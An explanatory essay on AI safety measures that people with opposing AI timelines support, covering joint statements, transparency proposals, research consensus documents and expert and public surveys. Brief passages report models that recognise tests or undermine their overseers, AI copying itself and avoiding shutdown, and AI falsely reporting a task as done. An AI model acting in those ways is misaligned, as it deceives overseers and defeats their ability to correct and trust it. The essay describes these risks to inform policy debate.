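# AI safety policies that people with opposing views support

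## What makes an AI safety policy "overdetermined"?

AI safety policy covers the laws, public programmes and company practices meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the disagreement over it stems from timelines. A timeline is a person's estimate, ideally a spread of probabilities, of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, thought there was about a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would do virtually everything the best human workers can do on a computer. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. Yet both men signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay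 in the magazine Asterisk that calls for independent auditors to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) during and at the end of training.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan want outside testing for different reasons. Kokotajlo fears that a company will automate its own research and lose control of the result, and an outside test might give some warning. Narayanan thinks the harm comes when people put AI to use, and an outside test helps them judge how far to trust it. If Kokotajlo turns out to be wrong about the speed of progress, Narayanan's reason still stands. A policy is overdetermined when several separate reasons support it, so that it stays justified if one of them fails. The word comes from philosophy, where an event is overdetermined if it has two causes and either would have been enough, as when two stones strike a window at the same moment.

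### Four properties that people run together

A policy can be overdetermined without having wide support, costing little, or working on any timeline. Each of these properties can also occur without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

Wide support for a policy can rest on very little. Everyone may back it for the same reason, in which case the whole argument for it fails if that reason turns out to be wrong. Or they may agree on a term without agreeing on what it would require. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who want policymakers to gather evidence before committing themselves, called for model evaluation, red teaming and incident reporting. A critique, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), pointed out that they did not specify what regulators should do about any of these. People who want a licensing agency could therefore endorse the list alongside people who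 want no agency at all.

A policy is overdetermined in the strict sense when it has several reasons that are each enough to justify it. Suppose a testing programme costs 10 units and brings two benefits, catching dangerous capabilities and catching ordinary product failures. If the benefits are worth 15 and 12, either one alone justifies the programme, so the policy is overdetermined. If they are worth 6 and 7, the programme is still worth having because their total of 13 exceeds the cost, but a critic who disproves either benefit removes the justification for the policy. In symbols, with benefits *b*₁ and *b*₂ and cost *c*, strict overdetermination requires both *b*₁ > *c* and *b*₂ > *c*, not just *b*₁ + *b*₂ > *c*.

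The reasons must also be separate, and in many lists they are not. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. They argue that companies are not on track to align the systems they are about to build, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training them. Both reasons depend for their urgency on the same premise, that AI able to replace human AI researchers is close.

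Low cost makes a policy more likely to be overdetermined, because a small benefit is enough to justify it, but low cost is neither necessary nor sufficient. A city's water mains are expensive, yet either drinking water or firefighting alone would justify them. A cheap reporting form may serve only one purpose or none.

Finally, a policy is robust to timelines if it does acceptably well whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or in 2060, even if it is the best choice in neither case. The term "low-regret" in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expresses a similar idea. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. Some measures are also worthwhile partly for their option value, the gain from being able to choose later with better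 information. But a robust policy can have only one reason behind it, if that reason holds on every timeline.

### The five measures

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and follow the limits their developers intend. It includes interpretability (trying to determine what a model is computing by examining its internal workings) and scalable oversight (trying to find ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check).

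Infrastructure here means shared resources for studying AI: public institutes that test models, computing power for researchers outside the large companies, and records of incidents in which AI systems did damage or nearly did. A company has little reason to pay for these alone, because its competitors would benefit equally.

Transparency means that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, disclose what they are doing about safety. The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Transparency also includes protecting whistleblowers, since some facts become public only through employees.

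An audit is an independent check of a developer's models or practices against stated criteria. This independence is hard to achieve. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outside testers in the United States still get only the access that company policy allows.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. Unlike auditors, who work from written criteria, red teamers look for failures that nobody anticipated.

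### Who is in the argument

Some forecasters expect a rapid takeoff. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that within a decade the impact of superhuman AI would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. In their scenario, progress accelerates because once AI systems can do the work of the people who build them, each generation speeds up the development of the next. They regard alignment research as indispensable because they expect every other means of control to fail against systems much more capable than people.

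Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their claim that a long causal chain runs from what a model can do to any effect on society. Someone has to turn the model into a product, users have to learn it, and firms and laws have to change around it. Each step limits how fast AI can change society, and an AI that improves its own design does not thereby remove the limits outside it. So they expect slow change even if capabilities advance quickly, and they tell readers not to treat disappointing or impressive models as evidence for or against their view. They say the view will have failed if AI matching top humans across the board is developed and deployed within the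 decade. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology *Adoption**, finds that people have so far taken up generative AI in an ordinary, even boring, way.

Advocates of a market-first approach worry more about bad regulation than about harm from AI. In its *TPI Comments on Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), written for the White House, the Technology Policy Institute warned that very little evidence exists on what to regulate, or whether to regulate at all, and advised against rules aimed at harms that remain theoretical. It also asked the government to involve the National Institute of Standards and Technology in developing ways to measure AI. Another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, matched each of several common fears about AI to a policy tool in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024). It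 recommended making companies publish their security policies to address data breaches, and publicly funding research to address models that reveal sensitive training data. People can support this kind of transparency and research funding without having a view on superintelligence.

Others want a halt, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In November 2026 he argued for global rules that would force companies to pause until safety catches up, according to the Hindustan Times article *India's strategic blueprint, challenging AI's financial sustainability* (2026). This camp now overlaps with the rapid-takeoff forecasters. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Ending such a pause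 would require some way to tell when safety has caught up, so its advocates have their own use for testing, even if they think testing alone is far too little.

Finally, some people care less about when transformative AI arrives than about the harm companies and governments are doing with the AI they already have. They worry about surveillance, discrimination, leaked personal data and the effects on schools and work. Some of them also distrust the debate's vocabulary. Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, gave a talk in November 2026 titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejecting the label that Narayanan and Kapoor offer as the sober alternative. This group's agreement with the others is more fragile than it looks, because an audit limited to catastrophic risks would not address most of its complaints.

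### How far apart the forecasts are

Some forecasters who already had short AI timelines shortened them further in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from the time horizon, a measure kept by the research nonprofit METR. It tracks the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The forecasters now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and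 Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, slightly earlier than before.

On 5 November, METR published a report by researchers who had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, one of the leading developers. They estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Within a week, Lifland and colleagues were all forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of that happening before 2029.

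It is unclear how much to trust the new dates. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, as Mother Jones noted, so outsiders cannot check the estimate that led forecasters to change their dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites data on AI's performance in real work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

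*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date assumes agreement before 2100, their answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent) and an unconditional median some years later.

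The 2028 and 2050 dates refer to different events. An automated coder has to replace one occupation at one kind of company. The Institute's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least nine tenths of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and be sold for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel also has to agree that all this has happened. The AI Futures forecasters assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, which the Institute's question did not assume. When the Institute asked its panel about something closer to coding, the two groups' dates were much closer.

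| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
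| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Medians of 2030 (experts) and 2028 (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

Wording alone may greatly change how researchers answer survey questions about AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises answers that published AI researchers gave the group AI Impacts in late 2024. They put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation would be automatable, they said 2098. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

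Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give AI between a one-in-three and a two-in-three chance of surpassing top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Such AI would be at least as capable as the Institute's AGI, yet the panel's median expert gave the Institute's AGI about a one-in-five chance by 2039. Cost and commercial release could explain a delay of a few years, but hardly more, so the forecasters also disagree about when such AI will be developed.

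The panel answered before METR's report appeared, and its members may have been too cautious even then. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked various groups' predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that experts had expected too little and superforecasters even less. That is a reason to move the 2050 figure slightly earlier, though forecasters who misjudge next year's test scores may still be right about how long firms will take to reorganise around the technology. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology policy and once sat on OpenAI's board, told a conference in October that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, took her remark as a theme of the meeting.

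Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year. This conclusion does not depend on the exact probability.

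## What have people with opposing forecasts agreed to in writing?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop on AI. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended, as did Sayash Kapoor and the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they couldn't. Their near-term predictions mostly overlapped, though they expected very different distant futures. Carlini then drafted a joint statement. Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Kapoor and Narayanan rewrote it with him until all of them were satisfied, and Asterisk published it that November.

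### The eleven points of 2025

The authors present their first five points as forecasts and the other six as policies. Much of the agreement depends on what they call strong AGI, which is AI that can do virtually everything people can do as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. This includes learning new work and operating without supervision.

| | What the authors agree on | What they still dispute |
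|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists | The *AI 2027* authors think it may stop being normal somewhat sooner |
| 2 | Strong AGI built and deployed within a decade would not be normal | Whether a company could build it in the lab, without slow feedback from the real world |
| 3 | AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much a high score reveals about real work |
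| 4 | AI may still fail at mundane tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Whether fixing those failures takes about ten years or much longer |
| 5 | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more |
| 6 | Alignment is unsolved and needs research | Whether other controls could do the job |
| 7 | Current AI must not control critical systems | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later |
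| 8 | Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | Nothing stated |
| 9 | Governments need the capacity to follow AI development | Nothing stated |
| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| 11 | Rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion in capability |

The forecasts were easier to agree to than they look. Point 2 is nearly true by definition, because an AI that learns new work as well as the best people could move on to new tasks as quickly as companies automated the old ones. Point 5 sets only a minimum, and neither point commits anyone to a date.

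In point 3, both sides agreed that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system could outscore the best people on every capability benchmark that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cited in their reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They disagree about what that would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the benchmarks measure what they appear to measure, so an AI with a superhuman score at fixing software bugs might still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is such a gap but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of research skill as important evidence of how close AI companies are to automating their own work.

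In point 4, the authors agreed that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on a standard website. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient departure time, but would not book a flight to London by accident and then report success. The authors also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would not be making scientific discoveries independently by then. The *AI 2027* authors only barely agreed. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all later than the dates they had given in April.

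Point 8 is the most detailed policy. Developers would have to disclose their safety measures and publish reports on why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors would test the systems, and whistleblowers would have stronger protection. Outside researchers would get safe harbours, so a company could not sue or ban them for probing its models in good faith. Under point 9, governments would test models for dangers to national security and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves. Point 10 has a safety argument as well as an economic one, since wider use shows people where AI is weak and gives defenders better tools against cyberattacks.

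The authors agreed on six policies but left open who would carry them out. None of the policies comes with an agency, a budget or a penalty.

### Where the agreement thins out

Two months before the joint essay, Kapoor and Narayanan explained in a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. In the joint essay, both camps kept their views instead of offering a middle ground, and listed the actions they would take despite their disagreement.

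All the authors expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests fail to detect. They want more research on reading a model's written-out reasoning, interpretability and scalable oversight. They also want controls that work even if a system is misaligned, and advise people to treat every system as if it might be.

Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is helpful, but expect other controls to help manage the effects of AI once people are using it. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree only about weaker systems, because they expect those controls to fail against strong AGI. Both groups can therefore support the same budget for alignment research and still disagree about what to do if the research is late. Society could continue to rely on the other controls if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, but if Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland are right, it would have no adequate defence and the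 obvious response would be to delay strong AGI.

The agreement on point 7 is similarly limited, because it covers only today's systems. Both camps would keep current AI from running data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decision-making on its own. The *AI 2027* camp says it might make sense to hand over important decisions one day, once someone has rigorously shown that a system is aligned or adequately controlled. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controlling AI to remain a job for people.

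### An earlier agreement on disclosure

Kokotajlo had reached an agreement with an opponent before. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, disagreed about the bill with Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. They still disagreed that October, when they put forward four measures together in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024):

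- **New capabilities.** When a developer first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, it would tell the public. It would not have to explain how it got there, and the federal AI Safety Institute could announce the news without naming the company.
- **Training goals.** A developer would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. Users could then tell whether strange behaviour was intended, and researchers could study the cases where it was not.
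- **Safety cases.** A developer would publish its argument for why a model will follow those principles, or at least will not cause a catastrophe. It could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the argument.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees could report violations of the law or extreme risks without suffering for it. Ball and Kokotajlo proposed to start from the wording in the final version of SB 1047, so they took one of their four measures from the bill that had divided them.

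Ball and Kokotajlo chose transparency because they thought it had fewer downsides than other regulation and was more likely to win wide support. Both were deeply uncertain about how capable AI would become. They also thought the public could not sensibly decide whether to regulate while a handful of companies kept the most advanced research to themselves. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it needed to. They also worried that a company could build a world-changing system known only to its own staff and perhaps a few senior officials.

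Ball and Kokotajlo did not need to agree on whether their measures should be compulsory, because a company could adopt each one voluntarily or a legislature could require it. The joint essay of 2025 went further, calling for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety measures and for independent auditors to examine the systems. Ball and Kokotajlo had relied on the public and other scientists to evaluate what companies published.

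### Larger groups, looser terms

On 18 and 19 May 2026, more than a hundred researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and of government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The meeting also included people who want different laws. Stuart Russell, who wants global rules that would force a pause, sat on the steering committee with Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large AI companies.

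The consensus they published in July covers four areas of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The contributors made the fourth a separate area, which it had not been the year before, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Kapoor and Narayanan had already proposed this kind of preparation as their main answer to catastrophic risk in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

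Across the four areas, the contributors called three problems critical in light of the past year. The first is misuse, especially for cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. The second is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The contributors estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by three to twelve months. The third is that some models can now recognise a test, or act to undermine the people overseeing them, so researchers need tests and controls that work even when models do this. The contributors also identified research that competitors could share with little downside, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. One example is filters that keep instructions for biological weapons out of training data.

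The contributors acknowledge that they do not all agree on how to prioritise these objectives. A funder who can afford only one of two projects will find good reasons for both but little help in choosing between them. The group also covered only technical research, not policy, so a company's employees could contribute without committing their employer to any new duty.

Other claims of agreement come from a third party that collects separate statements and puts them side by side. In March 2025 an American advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, in *The Elite Eight* (2025), listed eight proposals that it considered both effective and feasible given the support for them:

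1. Independent experts would audit the most capable new models for national security risks before release.
2. AI companies would have to publish their safety frameworks.
3. The government would help AI companies protect their technology from theft.
4. It would invest in research on explaining how models reach their outputs.
5. It would spend more on enforcing export controls, with an extra $75 million a year and a one-off $100 million for computer systems.
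6. Companies and officials would rehearse their response to AI emergencies.
7. Companies would have to report cyber breaches to the government.
8. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would keep its AI expertise.

The Center selected the supporting quotations itself, largely from submissions on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and described them as examples, not an exhaustive analysis. Some support much less than the proposal they accompany. The Center supported compulsory audits before release by quoting Google's request that the government "work with industry" on standard protocols and safeguards. It supported compulsory breach reports by quoting Google on the value of "expanded threat sharing with industry", which is a much weaker position than accepting a duty to report. It quoted nobody in support of published safety frameworks.

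NIST has the best-documented support, from Google, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Frontier Model Forum and the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The Chamber also called for more resources for export enforcement, and the Business Software Alliance wanted a larger, permanent programme of shared computing power for researchers. The quotations generally match proposals for government spending most closely and proposals to place duties on companies least closely.

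### What structured debate did not settle

None of these documents gives a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. An earlier attempt to resolve that question suggests their authors had good reason to avoid it. In March 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, on an eight-week debate it had organised the previous spring. The participants were eleven experts worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters.

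The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the debate, although the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

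Both groups also put the chance at about 90 per cent that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how fast the world would change. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, were fairly close, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

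The participants also looked for cruxes, events that would change minds by happening or not happening, usually by 2030. Even one of the best was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously, while the worried group would relax somewhat if years went by without one. Both sides therefore had a use for the same test, which may make it easier for them to cooperate.

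The exercise had only 22 participants. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, helped find the worried experts, and people from other networks might have given less extreme numbers. The debate also took place in 2023, before most of the progress that has since changed forecasts.

### Has the agreement lasted?

The 2025 agreement has held up better on policy than on forecasts. AI systems have increasingly saturated the major benchmarks, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, as all the authors thought likely. But Lifland and colleagues now give AI up to a 65 per cent chance of surpassing top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Anyone whose estimate is near that figure can hardly still accept point 4, that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

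Kapoor and Narayanan have not revised their view. *At a glance*, a guide to their own essays, lists one from June 2026 on why AI has not replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August on why AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. They had said in advance that high benchmark scores would prove little, so they had no need to change their view when the scores arrived. This is consistent, but it also means that benchmarks cannot settle the dispute.

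The joint essay anticipated this problem and described its writers' work together on measures that would show early on which future was coming. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) launched CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks. CRUX may prove useful to both camps, but only one of them helped to design it. The paper's authors include Narayanan, Helen Toner and Rishi Bommasani, and none of the people who wrote *AI 2027*.

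In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan again named transparency, auditing and safe harbours as areas where they agree with people who do not consider AI a normal technology. They complained that they had yet to see concrete federal action even in these areas.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main purpose, though, was to argue against stronger measures. The journalist Derek Thompson had written that the dangers of AI justify extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling some products. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation would require the government to license models and restrict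 open-weight ones, and would gain a few months at most. They would rather put the effort into defences, such as finding the security flaws in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They object less to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

The assumption that the lag is only a few months is a weak point in Kapoor and Narayanan's case. The contributors in Singapore estimate that open-weight models lag by three to twelve months, and a hospital could repair far more of its software in twelve months than in three. Restrictions might therefore be more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan think, though they would be just as intrusive.

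The *AI 2027* camp has moved towards measures that Kapoor and Narayanan resist. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues want to pause or substantially slow frontier development, and Kokotajlo has proposed a deal between the United States and China. A mandatory pause would restrict companies because of what their next models might do, so it meets the first of Kapoor and Narayanan's tests for an extraordinary measure. It would be compatible with the disclosure and auditing that both camps endorsed in 2025, and hard to enforce without them. In point 11 of the joint essay, both camps asked for the public to get information quickly about the latest trends in AI capability, but outsiders still cannot check the METR estimate behind the forecasters' new dates.

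## How broad is the support among experts and the public?

The joint statements came from people who had set out to find agreement, so surveys give a better idea of how many others share it. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 replied. The term meant companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence or do similar research.

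### What specialists think companies should do

Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and a majority agreed with 49 of the statements. All but one respondent (98 per cent) agreed that labs should assess risks before deploying a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits, restrict how people may use it, and carry out red teaming.

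Five statements had the lowest average ratings:

- Labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model (0.4).
- They should avoid releasing models much more capable than any that exist (0.6).
- They should let other labs scrutinise their work (0.7).
- They should notify the people a deployment will affect (0.9).
- They should notify the government before deployment (0.9).

Even these ratings are positive, and no more than about 16 per cent of respondents disagreed with any statement. But the most popular measures would mostly let a company carry on as planned once it passed a check, whereas a rule against jumps in capability would hold back its best product.

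Lab staff agreed with the list most, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 among academics. This may be partly because Schuett and colleagues based some of the statements on what labs were already doing or planning. Lab staff agreed less than others with some measures that would constrain their employers. They averaged 0.5 on notifying the government before deployment, compared with 1.5 among academics, and 1.4 on pausing development if a model shows dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 among everyone else. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people in each group.

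The 98 per cent figure does not establish a consensus across the whole field. Twenty-five of the 51 respondents worked at AGI labs, and Schuett and colleagues mostly invited people with a record of work on AGI safety and governance, so people who doubt that AGI is a useful concept had little chance to disagree. The survey also measured only agreement in principle. Respondents did not have to say, for example, whether a third-party audit would still be worthwhile if it delayed a product by three months. Schuett and colleagues accept that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, but they call this "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of the popular practices later.

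The survey did not ask people why they agreed or when they expected AGI to arrive, which is a more serious gap for judging whether these policies are overdetermined. Fifty people might support audits for many different reasons or all for the same one, and their ratings would look identical.

### Do the measures help against more than one danger?

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to separating the reasons. They asked experts to rate 27 measures against each of four dangers: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital networks; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful bias and discrimination. The experts then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Seventy-six of the 303 people invited completed the survey. About 38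 per cent specialised in AI safety, and the rest in one of the four dangers, so the sample included people whose main concern is the harm AI does already.

The table gives the share who agreed that each measure would effectively reduce a danger, for the dangers with the lowest and highest agreement.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
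| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Outside review of how a company runs its own tests | 63% | 83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66% | 75% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59% | 79% |
| Filtering what users ask and what models answer | 51% | 84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development if breached | 51% | 78% |

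A majority thought audits would help against all four dangers, and almost two thirds included them in their ten. So someone who thinks fears of AI-designed weapons are overblown could still want audits to prevent cyberattacks on hospitals. Support for whistleblower protection varied least from one danger to another, perhaps because an employee can report any kind of wrongdoing. Support for filtering depended far more on the danger.

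In their written comments, the experts also considered some measures better suited to certain harms than others. Several doubted that auditors would detect bias in a model or harms that build up slowly. They thought emergency drills were useful for sudden crises but much less so for discrimination or the gradual erosion of democracy. Many compared incident reporting to the system in aviation, where reports of near misses help prevent crashes, though one warned that regulators could receive more reports than they could use.

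These results are the best expert evidence that audits and reporting have several separate benefits. They do not show that the measures are overdetermined in the strict sense, where each benefit alone would outweigh the drawbacks, because the survey did not cover drawbacks. Uuk and colleagues warn that experts who think a measure would reduce a risk may still oppose adopting it. They also told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. Only about 8 per cent of respondents worked in industry, where people would have the most experience of what can go wrong in practice.

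European experts were much less confident about what would actually happen. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements. In mid-2024, 29 participants, mostly from EU institutions, universities and think tanks, separately rated how desirable and how likely each of several possible developments was.

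Eighty-six per cent thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it was likely. Nearly half wanted governments to severely restrict ever larger and more capable models on safety grounds, and 9 per cent expected governments to do so. Four in five thought AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up.

The panel also rejected, by 80 per cent to 10, continued EU reliance on industry to regulate itself through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. It rated enough resources for the enforcing authorities as the most important factor in keeping European rules effective as the technology changes. Panel members could not agree on whether the EU's AI Office would become a powerful enforcer. Their main doubt was whether the regulator would be competent, which Uuk and colleagues had told their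 respondents to assume.

Ojanen and colleagues asked the panel to rank the measures. Transparent, fair and trustworthy AI came first and safety evaluations of advanced models second. Citizen participation came last, although most of the panel considered it desirable and several praised it in their comments. Only about twenty people answered each question, so the exact percentages mean little, but the ranking shows how easily a popular measure can rank last.

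### What the public supports

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that experts and the public both worried there would be too little regulation of AI, although they differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions.

Americans strongly support the disclosure and outside testing that specialists recommend. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026. Eighty-nine per cent favoured making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". The same share wanted companies to have these systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 80 per cent would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

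People seem to care who tests AI for safety. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72 per cent of adults in a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release. 48 per cent wanted the government to run them, and 37 per cent wanted the companies to do so.

Democrats and Republicans give similar answers about specific measures. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a poll of 1,007 likely voters that the institute, an advocacy group, carried out in June 2026. Overall, 71 per cent supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13 per cent opposed it. The results by party were:

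| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, over no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 68% | 70% |
| Authorising the federal AI testing office | 67% | 66% |
| Safety standards led by government, over company-led ones | 67% | 61% |
| A formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% |
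| Federal national-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |

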